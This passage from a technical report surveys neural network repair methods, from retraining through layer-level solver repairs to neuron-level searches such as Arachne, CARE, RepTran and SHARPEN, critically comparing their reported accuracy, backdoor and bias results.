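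The group names don't reliably indicate how much training takes place. Retraining can start from the existing weights, as the routine at IEE does. On MNIST, HUDD ran for about a minute and DeepRepair for 70 minutes. Yu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1 and up to 500 passes over the data, which is a substantial amount of training. Recording the learning rate, the number of passes, and how far the new data or objective departs from the old is more informative than the group name.

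The effect of Editable Training on accuracy varies widely with the set-up. When Sinitsin and colleagues applied the lighter version to an ImageNet DenseNet169, the test error fell slightly, from about 25.5% to 24.4%. In the 16-method study, Editable Training reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet DenseNet121 by more than ten points.

### The case for changing every weight

The main advantage of retraining is that nobody has to find the faulty weights. Zhang and Chan argued in 2021 that pinpointing them among millions was not yet feasible, and a neuron-level method that picks the wrong ones may leave the error in place. Retraining avoids this risk, though the engineer still has to find what is wrong with the data.

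You et al. add that neurons work together, so changing a few can disrupt the rest, whereas retraining lets all of them adjust at once. This plausibly explains their results, but they did not test it separately.

Retraining also needs no particular architecture. Song, Sun and colleagues (2022) present *AIREPAIR*, a platform for running several repair tools on the same networks. They note that searching directly for better weights becomes unmanageable in networks with millions of parameters, while retraining still works. In practice, though, retraining does not work well on every network. Three of the six retraining methods in the 16-method study lowered at least one network's accuracy by more than ten points.

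The largest reported gains come from networks that start with low accuracy. Song and colleagues found that DeepRepair raised the accuracy of a ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, by 21.42 points from 44.16%. Zhang and Chan's much smaller ResNet-20 reached 55.43% on the same dataset with ordinary training, so much of that gain may come from making up for the ResNet34's inadequate training. On CIFAR-10, where Song and colleagues' three networks started above 91%, Apricot lowered the accuracy of all three and DeepRepair lowered the accuracy of two.

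### The case against

Training is slow, and some methods require many training runs. In Zhang and Chan's experiments, an ordinary ResNet-20 took 41 minutes to train, and each of Apricot's partial copies took just under 3. The 16-method study used 20 copies, which would take about 55 minutes at that rate, longer than the original training, before any repair began. Methods that avoid this extra training mostly need extra images instead, and for HUDD and HybridRepair people have to label them.

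Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues note in *DeepPatch* that retraining on many adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool the network, often lowers accuracy on normal inputs. One remedy is to include the old data in retraining, as DeepRepair and FSGMix do. Another is to penalise changes to weights that matter for what the network already does. When Sinitsin and colleagues added such a penalty to edits of an ordinary ResNet-18, the average change in test error fell from 1.77 to 1.24 points, but about 2% of the edits no longer succeeded within ten steps.

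Finally, retraining does not guarantee a correct result for any particular input. It lowers the average loss, which can fall while the network still misclassifies the image that prompted the repair. *Arachne* makes this objection to Apricot, which aims to improve general accuracy and may not remove a specific confusion between two classes. Editable Training is a partial exception, because its editor continues until the chosen image has the chosen label or the steps run out. Even when the edit succeeds, the guarantee covers only that image, and a later edit or round of training can undo it.

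## Repairing chosen layers

Several layer-level methods can guarantee a correct answer on a particular image, which ordinary retraining cannot. They express the desired predictions as constraints on the weights of one layer and pass these to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying every constraint or shows that none exist. Other methods train a few layers with ordinary gradient descent. These work on larger networks, but the engineer has to choose the layers.

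### A last-layer repair by hand

The last layer is the easiest to repair. The earlier layers don't change, so each image always gives the last layer the same hidden values, and each class score is a weighted sum of those values.

Take a network with two hidden values, two classes and no biases. Class a has the weights (1, 0) and class b has (0, 1). An image of class a has the hidden values (1, 2), so a scores 1, b scores 2, and the network wrongly answers b. Suppose the engineer changes only a's weights, by δ = (δ₁, δ₂), and wants a to lead by 0.1. The constraint is

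1 + δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 2.1, or δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 1.1

The smallest change, measured as ordinary distance, points in the direction of the hidden values:

δ = 1.1 × (1, 2) / (1² + 2²) = (0.22, 0.44)

Class a now has the weights (1.22, 0.44) and scores 2.10 on this image.

A second image has the hidden values (0.5, 0.8), and the network correctly classified it as b, by 0.8 to 0.5. After the repair, a scores 1.22 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.962, so the network misclassifies the image as a. Before the repair, b won whenever the second hidden value was larger than the first. Now the second value must be more than about 2.18 times the first, and every image with a ratio between 1 and 2.18 has changed from b to a.

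The usual remedy is to add constraints for images the network already gets right. If b must keep a lead of 0.1 on the second image, the smallest change becomes (−2.4, 1.75), six times as large as before. The network now classifies both images correctly, but on an easy image of class a with hidden values (2, 1), a's score falls from 2 to −1.05, below b's score of 1. With a third constraint to protect that image, the problem has no solution, even if b's weights can change too.

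Adding a bias would make this small example repairable, because it adds another unknown. Real last layers have many more weights but can have the same problem. *WARP* (2026), which presents a repair method for language transformers, notes that the size of the last layer depends on the number of classes, so a two-class task leaves few weights to adjust for a large repair set. WARP therefore changes a layer before the classifier.

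The damage can be severe. MDNN, an early method, uses a solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that makes the repair. Its developers used it to remove watermarks, which are images with arbitrary labels that a network's owner plants to prove ownership. Fu and Li, who introduced REASSURE in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, measured the repaired networks' accuracy on MNIST. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.5% when one watermark was removed, to 57.1% when five were removed, and to 6.7%, worse than random guessing, when 25 were removed.

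### Repairing earlier layers

A change to an earlier layer is harder to calculate because it also affects which later neurons are active. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later neuron can therefore be active or inactive, and the solver may have to consider every combination. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* notes that repairing even one layer is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

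PRDNN avoids the problem by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy determines which neurons are on, and the other computes their values. The repair changes only the second copy, so the on/off pattern stays the same and the output depends linearly on the weights of the repaired layer. However, the network has twice as many parameters and, as Fu and Li point out, its output can jump between two nearly identical inputs.

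*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses the pattern of which neurons are on and off as a target for repair. For each class, it finds a pattern that is common when the network answers correctly, then solves for small weight changes that produce this pattern on the failing images. In the paper's worked example, the first of two neurons is off and the second is on when the network correctly answers class 0, but both are on for the failing input. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the first neuron off and corrects the answer. A second failing input already has the same pattern as a correctly classified one, so this kind of repair cannot help, and *NNrepair* changes the last layer instead.

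NNrepair solves a separate repair problem for each class, producing an "expert" network each time. It then combines these networks, for example by voting or by merging their weight changes. A correct pattern makes a correct answer likely but not certain, and the method gives no formal guarantee.

3M-DNN can change several layers. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem as

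minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the network with weights θ + δ gives the correct class for every x in S

where S is the set of failing inputs. 3M-DNN splits the network into parts, chooses new values for the layer where they meet, and solves a single-layer problem for each part. It repeats this with other values until time runs out and keeps the smallest total change. In a toy network, changing two layers needed a total change of 2.11, compared with 2.21 for one layer.

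The advantage of changing two layers almost disappeared in the main experiment, on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Over 2,000 single-image repairs, the average weight change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with the last layer alone, and the average accuracy afterwards was 93.97% and 93.94%. The last-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer, up to a limit of 1,000 seconds. With either method, the worst single-image repair left the network with an accuracy of about 58.5%, so keeping the weight change small did not reliably prevent a large loss of accuracy.

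REASSURE limits the change in the network's output instead. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE finds the region around a failing input and adds a patch:

repaired output = f(x) + σ(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − σ(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

Here f is the original network, σ is ReLU, p is a linear correction, and K is at least as large as p can get. The function g equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. The two added terms together equal p(x) where g is 1, and both are 0 where g is 0.

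In an example by Fu and Li, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. The network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the region around this point, and the smallest correction that keeps the region within the limit is −½x₁ − ½x₂. This lowers the output from 2.6 to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9) and from 3 to 2 at (1, 1), where the original output is highest.

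### What the guarantees cover

| Tool | What it changes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| NNrepair | Some weights in one layer | Nothing for the combined network |
| 3M-DNN | One layer in each part of the network | Correct answers on the listed inputs, if it finds a repair |
| PRDNN | One layer of a doubled network | Correct answers on listed inputs or throughout listed regions, if it finds a repair |
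| REASSURE | An added patch | Correct answers throughout the region of each listed input, and no change in regions that do not border it |

None of these guarantees ensures that accuracy on new images will rise. Fu and Li repaired an MNIST network with a test accuracy of 98.0%, using failing images from the test set itself. After REASSURE repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 of them, accuracy was 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the repaired images account for the whole gain. The regions were probably too small to contain other test images, which would explain why the patches did not change accuracy on them. PRDNN also corrected all 100 images, but accuracy fell to 96.1%, which means the network misclassified about 290 more of the other images than before.

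The results were less clear on a larger network, a version of AlexNet with ten ImageNet classes and about 60 million parameters. Its accuracy was 83.1% before repair. After 50 repairs, it was 81.3% with REASSURE and 68.9% with PRDNN. Retraining corrected only 48 of the 50 images but kept accuracy at 82.1%. An engineer who has the training data and does not need all 50 images corrected might reasonably prefer retraining.

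*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the guarantees to individual fairness, the requirement that similar individuals get similar predictions. It changes the final layer so that the network provably meets this requirement, but only for inputs in a chosen set around each repair example.

### Why solvers scale badly

A guarantee for a whole region takes much more time and memory than one for a single image. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that earlier methods list either every on/off pattern in the region or every corner. A box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners. Each extra dimension doubles that number, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions. For a 16-dimensional box, APRNN, a successor to PRDNN that keeps the original architecture, built a linear program with over a billion coefficients.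 Solving it took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

REASSURE and the 2026 fairness method avoid listing corners by using duality, a standard technique that replaces a condition on every point in a region with a finite set of linear constraints. But REASSURE's patches can be large. On AlexNet, Fu and Li attached the patch near the end of the network, where it added 500,000 parameters on average. At the input, it would have needed about 1,000 times as many, or roughly eight times the size of the original network. Attaching the patch later also makes the repair local only in terms of the network's internal features, not the input images.

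Both kinds of limit affected the comparison by You and colleagues. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on DenseNet121. Because it needs so much computation, they had already limited it to repairing one part of each network, so their layer-level averages do not test its ability to change several layers together. REASSURE could be used only on LeNet5 and VGG16 because its practical version needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers. In theory, it also applies to convolutional layers, since they are linear.

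ProRepair, a tool by Ma and colleagues, changes a network's early layers and keeps the later ones fixed. It finds a box of internal feature values that the later layers classify correctly, and adjusts the early layers to move the failing input's features towards that box. If it cannot verify the repair for a whole region, it splits the region and tries again. In their tests, ProRepair corrected all 36 violations of safety properties, compared with 8 for the best earlier method. It repaired single inputs 5 to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods with guarantees. However, the type of verification it uses can handle networks of up to around 100,000 neurons, and even the modified AlexNet has 650,000.

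### Last-layer against intermediate-layer repair

Usman and colleagues compared repairing the last layer with repairing the fully connected layer just before it. They tested the repairs on ordinary errors, backdoors and adversarial examples. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network and fault | Faulty images, intermediate layer | Faulty images, last layer | Ordinary images, intermediate layer | Ordinary images, last layer |
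|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (96.34%), ordinary errors | – | – | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| MNIST (98.89%), ordinary errors | – | – | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (81.04%), ordinary errors | – | – | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| MNIST, backdoor | +1.81 | +45.56 | −0.01 | −3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | +0.81 | +3.77 | +0.02 | −0.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial | +3.87 | +10.40 | −4.15 | −3.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | +0.34 | +0.27 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

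Last-layer repair worked much better against the MNIST backdoor, raising accuracy on images with the trigger from 10.38% to 55.94%, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images more. The gains on ordinary errors are tiny, since 0.03 percentage points is three images in 10,000. Usman and colleagues conclude that neither layer is consistently better.

Even that conclusion mixes the effect of the layer chosen with the effect of how it was repaired. Each last-layer expert could change only five weights and used five failing images and five correct ones, plus up to 100 ordinary images in the backdoor and adversarial tests. Usman and colleagues kept these numbers small because larger problems often had no solution. The intermediate-layer repairs used over 100 images for each class and a tenth of the weights leading into each suspicious neuron. The table also shows the best of several ways to combine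 the experts, chosen by test accuracy, which makes both columns look better. For the last row, their appendix lists a better intermediate-layer gain of 1.80 points from a repair that used ten additional ordinary images.

PRDNN allows a cleaner comparison between layers, because the solver and the constraints stay the same. Fu and Li used it to correct a small collision-avoidance network for aircraft that was 97.9% accurate before repair. Repairing 20 faulty regions through the first layer reduced accuracy to 83.1% and broke 8% of a set of previously correct regions. Repairing them through the last layer reduced accuracy to 70.5% and broke 66% of the correct regions. This is one network with three inputs, but it shows that changing the layer that is easiest to solve for can do the most harm.

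### Surgical fine-tuning

Gradient descent avoids the solver's limits on size, at the price of the guarantee. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied what happens when it may change only some layers. They took networks trained on one kind of data and adapted them to another, using a small set of labelled examples. For a network with layer weights θ₁ to θₙ and a chosen set of layers S, surgical fine-tuning means

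minimise L(f(θ₁, …, θₙ)) over θᵢ for i in S

where L is the average loss on the new examples and all other layers keep their trained weights. If S contains every layer, this is ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

At the time, the common practice was to fine-tune the last few layers. Lee and colleagues found that the best choice depended on how the data had changed:

- For corrupted images, such as blurred ones, the first block of layers was best. On CIFAR-10 it beat fine-tuning the whole network by almost 3 percentage points on average.
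- When the classes stayed the same but contained different subgroups, such as other kinds of vegetable, a middle block was best.
- When the relation between features and labels changed, the last layer was best. In one test they simply renumbered the CIFAR-10 classes, which leaves the useful features of each image unchanged.

Two datasets with naturally occurring changes fit this pattern. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose lighting varies between hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images in which the shape and spacing of buildings vary between regions. The table shows an image transformer's accuracy on the new data.

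| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer, the earliest | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Training the wrong layers can work less well than training all of them. Training the last three blocks gave the best results on FMoW but barely improved results on Camelyon17. Training all the layers can also fail badly. When Lee and colleagues adapted an ImageNet network to a stream of corrupted images without labels, updating every weight reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

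Restricting training to certain layers helps because there are few new examples, and on CIFAR-10 the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. The comparison also somewhat favours surgical fine-tuning, because it compares the best of several blocks with a single way of training the whole network. These figures measure accuracy on the new data, not how many of the old answers each choice broke.

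### Testing every choice of three layers

An engineer repairing a network often does not know what kind of change caused the errors, and so needs a diagnosis to choose which layers to repair. Lee and colleagues chose the layers automatically from the gradients of the loss. This beat training the whole network but did not beat the best manual choice. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested a similar diagnosis against every possible alternative.

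The network was a ResNet-18 that made 453 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Pasichnyk divided it into seven groups of layers and measured the loss gradient in each group on the misclassified images. The gradients were largest in the first convolutional layer and the second and third of the four main blocks. Retraining only these three groups for 30 passes corrected seven more errors than it introduced. An earlier version of the paper presented such gains as evidence that this diagnosis finds the right layers to repair.

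Pasichnyk repeated the repair with all 35 possible choices of three groups out of seven. The choice based on the diagnosis ranked 11th, and a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The best choice produced a net gain of 18 correctly classified images and the worst a net loss of 20, a range of less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

The diagnosis was still somewhat informative. The 15 choices that included the third block, which had the largest gradient, gained 6.2 images on average, while the other 20 lost 1.4. Choosing the three groups with the smallest gradients gave the second-worst result, a loss of 14 images. Pasichnyk concludes that the gradients are more useful for deciding which layers to leave alone than which to repair. But the first normalisation layer, which had the second-smallest gradient, was part of all three of the best choices.

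The diagnosis picked the same three groups in a second network, which was trained with a different optimiser and made 647 errors instead of 453. Pasichnyk takes this as a sign that the diagnosis works whatever the optimiser. But it may also mean that the gradients mostly reflect the architecture, and so would be little help in finding what went wrong in a particular network. Repairing the second network corrected its errors on 146 images and introduced errors on 148 others.

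Pasichnyk also compared layer-level repair with retraining individually selected weights, starting from the network with 453 errors. In three of the four repairs, the choice of what to change was based on "friction", a quantity that a different optimiser records for each weight during training.

| What the repair changed | Images corrected | Images broken | Net | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
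|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layer groups, chosen by gradient | 62 | 55 | +7 | 13.7% | 0.55% |
| Three layer groups, chosen by friction | 62 | 40 | +22 | 13.7% | 0.40% |
| The 30% of weights with the highest friction | 42 | 59 | −17 | 9.3% | 0.59% |
| The 15% of weights with the highest friction | 46 | 56 | −10 | 10.2% | 0.56% |

Both layer-level repairs corrected more images and broke fewer than either repair of individual weights. The three friction-based repairs are the fairest to compare because they use the same diagnosis. They also changed similar amounts of the network, since the three layer groups chosen by friction contain roughly a quarter of its weights. The result is evidence against the idea that a more finely targeted repair does less damage. Pasichnyk suggests that choosing weights individually leaves too much freedom to overfit, but did not test this explanation.

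The size of the difference is uncertain. All four repairs started from the same trained network, and when Pasichnyk repeated the best repair in the 35-choice test, its net gain fell from 22 images to 9. Two runs of the gradient-based repair differed by only one image, so the drop may come partly from changes to the procedure. Pasichnyk reports no repeat runs for the individual-weight repairs. Those repairs also used only one way of choosing weights, and neuron-level methods that search for new values instead of retraining might do better.

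## Repairing chosen neurons or weights

When Pasichnyk retrained individually chosen weights by gradient descent, the repairs broke more answers than they corrected. Most neuron-level methods search for new values instead of using gradient descent. They first score neurons or weights by how much each appears to contribute to an error and pick the highest-scoring ones, a step called localisation. In the adjustment step, they look for values that correct the failing inputs without changing the other answers.

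The same search might succeed with other weights, so repeating it on randomly chosen weights is a good test of localisation. The papers on CARE, RepTran and SHARPEN, three of the methods below, all include such a test.

### How Arachne chooses weights

Arachne gives every weight two scores. Gradient loss measures how much the network's loss changes when the weight changes slightly. Forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output. For a weight w_ij that connects neuron i to neuron j:

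gradient loss = | ∂L / ∂w_ij |

forward impact = ( o_i w_ij / Σ_l o_l w_lj ) × ∂O / ∂o_j

Here o_i and o_j are the outputs of the two neurons, L is the loss, O is the network's final output, and the sum covers every neuron l that feeds neuron j. The fraction is the weight's share of the input to neuron j, and the derivative measures how strongly neuron j affects the final output. If a weight supplies half of neuron j's input, and the final output rises by 0.8 for each unit of o_j, the forward impact is 0.4.

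Arachne computes both scores on the failing inputs and on an equal number of correctly classified ones. It then combines them to favour weights that matter more for the failures:

combined score = score on failing inputs / (1 + score on correct inputs)

The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the comparison when the scores are small. A weight that scores 0.02 on both sets has a combined score of 0.0196, almost the same as the 0.02 given to a weight that scores 0.02 on the failures and 0 on the correct inputs.

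The two measures can disagree, so Arachne keeps the Pareto front, which contains every weight that no other weight beats on both. Take four weights with these combined scores:

| Weight | Gradient loss | Forward impact | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | No, B is higher on both |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |

Arachne would change A, B and D. It selects D despite its low gradient loss because no other weight has a higher forward impact. The engineer cannot set how many weights Arachne changes, because the scores determine that number regardless of how many the repair needs.

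### How Arachne changes them

Arachne finds new values for the chosen weights by differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate repairs. Each candidate is a list of values for those weights.

1. Draw the first candidates at random, close to the weights the network has already learned.
2. For each candidate X, pick three others and compute V = X₁ + F × (X₂ − X₃), where F is a random number that controls the size of the change.
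3. Replace some of the values in X with those from V, always at least one.
4. Put the new values into the network and score its answers on the failing and the correct inputs. Keep the new candidate if it scores at least as well as X.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and use the best candidate.

If X₁, X₂ and X₃ set a weight to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50, and F is 0.5, the new value is 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.50. The method needs no gradients at this stage, so it can optimise the number of correct answers directly.

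*Arachne* reports that its repairs corrected an average of 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted kind, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, which took tens of times longer. This measure favours Arachne, since Apricot tries to raise overall accuracy. Arachne also raised a gender classifier's accuracy on images of women from 86.8% to 88.8% without new data.

The first version of the method searched only the last layer's weights. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, report that it corrected 27.5% of the most frequent type of misclassification in a CIFAR-10 network. They also ask whether a trained network can contain a "fault", since nobody wrote a mistake into it and engineers expect some errors. They had no collection of known faults to test on, so they created some by stopping training early. These errors probably involve many weights, so correcting them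 by changing a few does not show that those few caused them.

### CARE and causal effects

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, argue that gradients show only statistical association. Their method, CARE, intervenes on the network instead. It holds one neuron at a fixed value β, runs the network on many inputs, and averages a measure of misbehaviour, y:

attribution of neuron x = E[ y | do(x = β) ]

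CARE gives each neuron an attribution, which measures how much the neuron affects the fault. For bias, the fault is measured as the difference between the network's outputs for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. For a backdoor, it is measured as the score of the attacker's class. CARE selects the neurons with the highest attribution, up to 10% of the total. Because it tests one neuron at a time, it could miss a fault that depends on two neurons acting together.

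CARE then adjusts the selected neurons' weights by particle swarm optimisation. Each candidate repair is a particle with a position x, which is its list of weights, and a velocity v:

v ← ωv + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has found, g is the best position any particle has found, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and ω controls how much of the old velocity remains. The search minimises (1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy), so a larger α gives accuracy more weight.

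On three networks that predict income, credit risk or bank customers' decisions, CARE reduced bias by between 28% and 99%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. On three image classifiers with backdoors, it reduced the backdoor success rate from over 98% to under 1%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. The backdoor result is weaker than these figures suggest, because Sun and colleagues used the same test images and the same approximate trigger, reconstructed from each network, both to guide the repair and to measure its success. They did not test the repaired networks on the attacker's original trigger.

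They also ran the same search on weights chosen in other ways. The table averages six bias repairs and three backdoor repairs.

| Weights the search could change | Reduction in bias | Accuracy lost, bias repairs | Reduction in backdoor success | Accuracy lost, backdoor repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 61.9% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | None |
| Chosen by gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 points | 27.4% | 0.2 points |
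| Chosen at random | 73.7% | 11.8 points | 6.4% | 2.3 points |
| All weights | 67.8% | 20.1 points | 36.2% | 0.4 points |

Repairing the neurons CARE chose worked clearly better against backdoors than repairing randomly chosen ones. Repairing random neurons reduced bias more than CARE did, but it also lowered accuracy far more. It is easy to reduce bias by damaging a network, since a network that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups alike.

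In the last row, the search over all weights had only as much time as CARE's smaller search and did not converge. This shows that particle swarm optimization works poorly with many weights. It is not evidence against model-level repair, because gradient-based retraining might still have succeeded.

### Four other methods

You and colleagues describe four more methods that combine other kinds of localisation and adjustment:

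| Method | How it chooses neurons or weights | How it sets new values |
|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | Gradients that are larger on failures than on correct inputs | Gradient descent |
| INNER | Probes that estimate each neuron's part in the unwanted behaviour | Optimisation that moves the features of failing inputs towards normal ones |
| GenMuNN | Suspicion scores for weights, using spectrum analysis, a technique from software debugging | A genetic algorithm that mutates the weights |
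| VeRe | Bounds from formal verification that estimate the benefit of repairing each neuron | Optimisation based on the same bounds |

I-REPAIR is meant for engineers who have a few failing images but not the training set. VeRe is the most restricted because it can repair only fully connected layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. NeuRecover, which this report covers with other methods for avoiding regressions, also compares the network with earlier versions from its training.

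### RepTran and the number of weights

RepTran (2026) adapts Arachne to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It repairs the feed-forward part of the network's last block, which has about 4.7 million weights. It multiplies both of Arachne's scores by a neuron score, which is high if the neuron is strongly active on the failures and its activity varies differently on failures than on correct inputs. It then changes the weights with the highest combined scores, using differential evolution as Arachne does.

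The experiments used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each dataset had nine repair tasks: three common confusions between two classes, three classes that the network predicted too often, and three that it often missed. Each repair had 14 to 56 failing images to work from, and the repair rate was measured only on errors of the targeted kind in a separate test set.

| Method | Weights changed | Average repair rate | Average break rate |
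|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran's lead over Arachne comes mostly from the number of weights it selects for repair. *RepTran* also tests a modified Arachne that selects a fixed number of the highest-scoring weights. It compares the methods by the harmonic mean of the repair rate and one minus the break rate. With 472 weights each, RepTran scored 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and the modified Arachne scored 0.908. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 0.814 and 0.811. With 944 weights each, the modified Arachne was slightly ahead on both datasets.

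Localisation still mattered a great deal, since 472 random weights scored only 0.141 and 0.189. But the two methods chose largely different weights, with a median overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no shared weights) to 1 (identical sets). If two mostly different sets of weights can correct the same errors about equally well, neither set is the sole cause. Localisation seems to find weights that a search can adjust to correct the error, which is useful but does not show what caused the error.

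### What a targeted repair costs

On the first CIFAR-100 task, RepTran corrected 20 of the 21 test images with the targeted confusion (95.2%). Its break rate, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, was 0.9%. The original network classified 9,118 of the 10,000 test images correctly (91.18%), so the repair broke about 82 correct answers, or four for every targeted error it fixed.

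On those figures alone, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points. The repair may also have corrected some of the network's other 861 errors by chance, and it would have needed to correct 62 of them to leave accuracy unchanged. *RepTran* does not report how many the repair corrected.

Across all 18 tasks, the published rates imply that RepTran fixed about 265 targeted errors and broke about 2,400 correct answers, about nine for each fix. Arachne fixed about 55 and broke about 240, though rounding makes its total less certain. The worst case was a class that the Tiny-ImageNet network often missed. RepTran fixed about 12 of 13 errors and broke about 490 correct answers, but the harmonic mean for this repair is still high, at 0.925, because it gives equal weight to the share of the 13 errors fixed and the share of the 8,634 correct answers preserved.

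The way RepTran scores candidates helps to explain the damage. The search maximises

average score on correct images + 10 × average score on failing images

where an image scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly and less if it does not. The first CIFAR-100 task had 19 failing images to guide the repair, and the repair set should contain roughly 9,000 correct ones. If the search averages over all of them, fixing one failing image is worth as much as keeping more than 4,000 correct ones. Reducing the factor from 10 to 1 made no significant difference in the experiments, perhaps because one fix would still outweigh more than 400 broken answers. An engineer who wants fewer side effects would have to count images instead of averaging each set separately.

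A repair that breaks four or nine correct answers for each one it fixes is not worth making if all errors matter equally, but it can be acceptable if the targeted error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, is much more serious than the new ones.

### Selected weights against a whole layer

*RepTran* also compares its method with PRoViT, which normally repairs a network's final layer. Here, PRoViT could change the whole feed-forward part from which RepTran picked 472 weights. This comes close to comparing layer-level and neuron-level repair in the same place, although the procedures also differ. The table shows PRoViT's average results relative to RepTran's.

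| PRoViT version | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Gradient descent | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| One pass of gradient descent, then solver | +5% | −20% | +51% |

*RepTran* correctly concludes that no version of PRoViT is better on all three measures, but the combined version repaired more errors and broke fewer correct answers than RepTran did. Although RepTran's repairs took only eight minutes on average, most engineers would accept a longer wait for a better repair. PRoViT's solver alone is less practical, because it ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet tasks.

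Gradient descent broke fewer answers than RepTran on 10 of the 18 tasks. Much of its average break rate comes from a single task, where it broke more than three times as many as RepTran. It repaired more errors than RepTran on 15 tasks, usually in a few seconds.

The combined version of PRoViT seems to have done more repeatable damage than RepTran, but not more damage overall. In each group of three tasks, it broke between 48 and 199 images that no other method broke, while RepTran broke between 3 and 101 that no other method did. *RepTran* attributes this difference to PRoViT's larger changes. But the count includes only images that a method broke in all five runs, and a random search may break different images each time. PRoViT's average break rate was also lower than RepTran's.

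### SHARPEN

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe SHARPEN in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. SHARPEN finds suspicious layers first and then suspicious neurons within them, using scores based on Shapley values, which divide a result among the parts that contributed to it. Computing these values exactly is impractical for a large network, so SHARPEN uses a fast approximation called Deep SHAP.

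To repair a backdoor, SHARPEN runs a clean copy and an attacked copy of the network on the same triggered image. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its contributions in the two copies, and a layer's score is the average of its neurons' scores. SHARPEN then changes the highest-scoring neurons with CMA-ES, a search that learns which weights should change together.

As with CARE, the strongest evidence for the localisation comes from swapping the chosen neurons for others:

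| Fault | Reduction, highest-scoring neurons | Reduction, random neurons | Reduction, lowest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial bias, census data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

For the backdoor and the adversarial examples, the choice of neurons made nearly all the difference. Bias again fell even with random neurons.

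The backdoor test assumes that the defender has a clean copy of the network from before the attack. Defenders rarely do, and one who did could use that copy instead of repairing the attacked network. The adversarial test is also easier than a real attack, because its examples came from attacks on the original network, and a real attacker could compute new ones against the repaired network.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also ran other repair methods on their backdoored networks, and performance depended heavily on the network. CARE reduced a backdoor's success by 98% on a VGG13 network for CIFAR-10, with a 13% relative loss of accuracy. On a larger VGG16 network with full-size photographs, it ran for 11 hours and reduced backdoor success by at most 2%. I-REPAIR was much faster and took about 12 seconds on the VGG13 network, but accuracy fell by 18% and 28% for two of the three attacks. SHARPEN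 took half a minute on the VGG13 network and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5%.

At least one figure in the comparison must be wrong. INNER reportedly raised one network's accuracy by 19.86%, but that network started at 86.89%, so the result would be above 100%. The error inflates INNER's average and makes the exact ranking of the other methods unreliable.

### Edits by a language model

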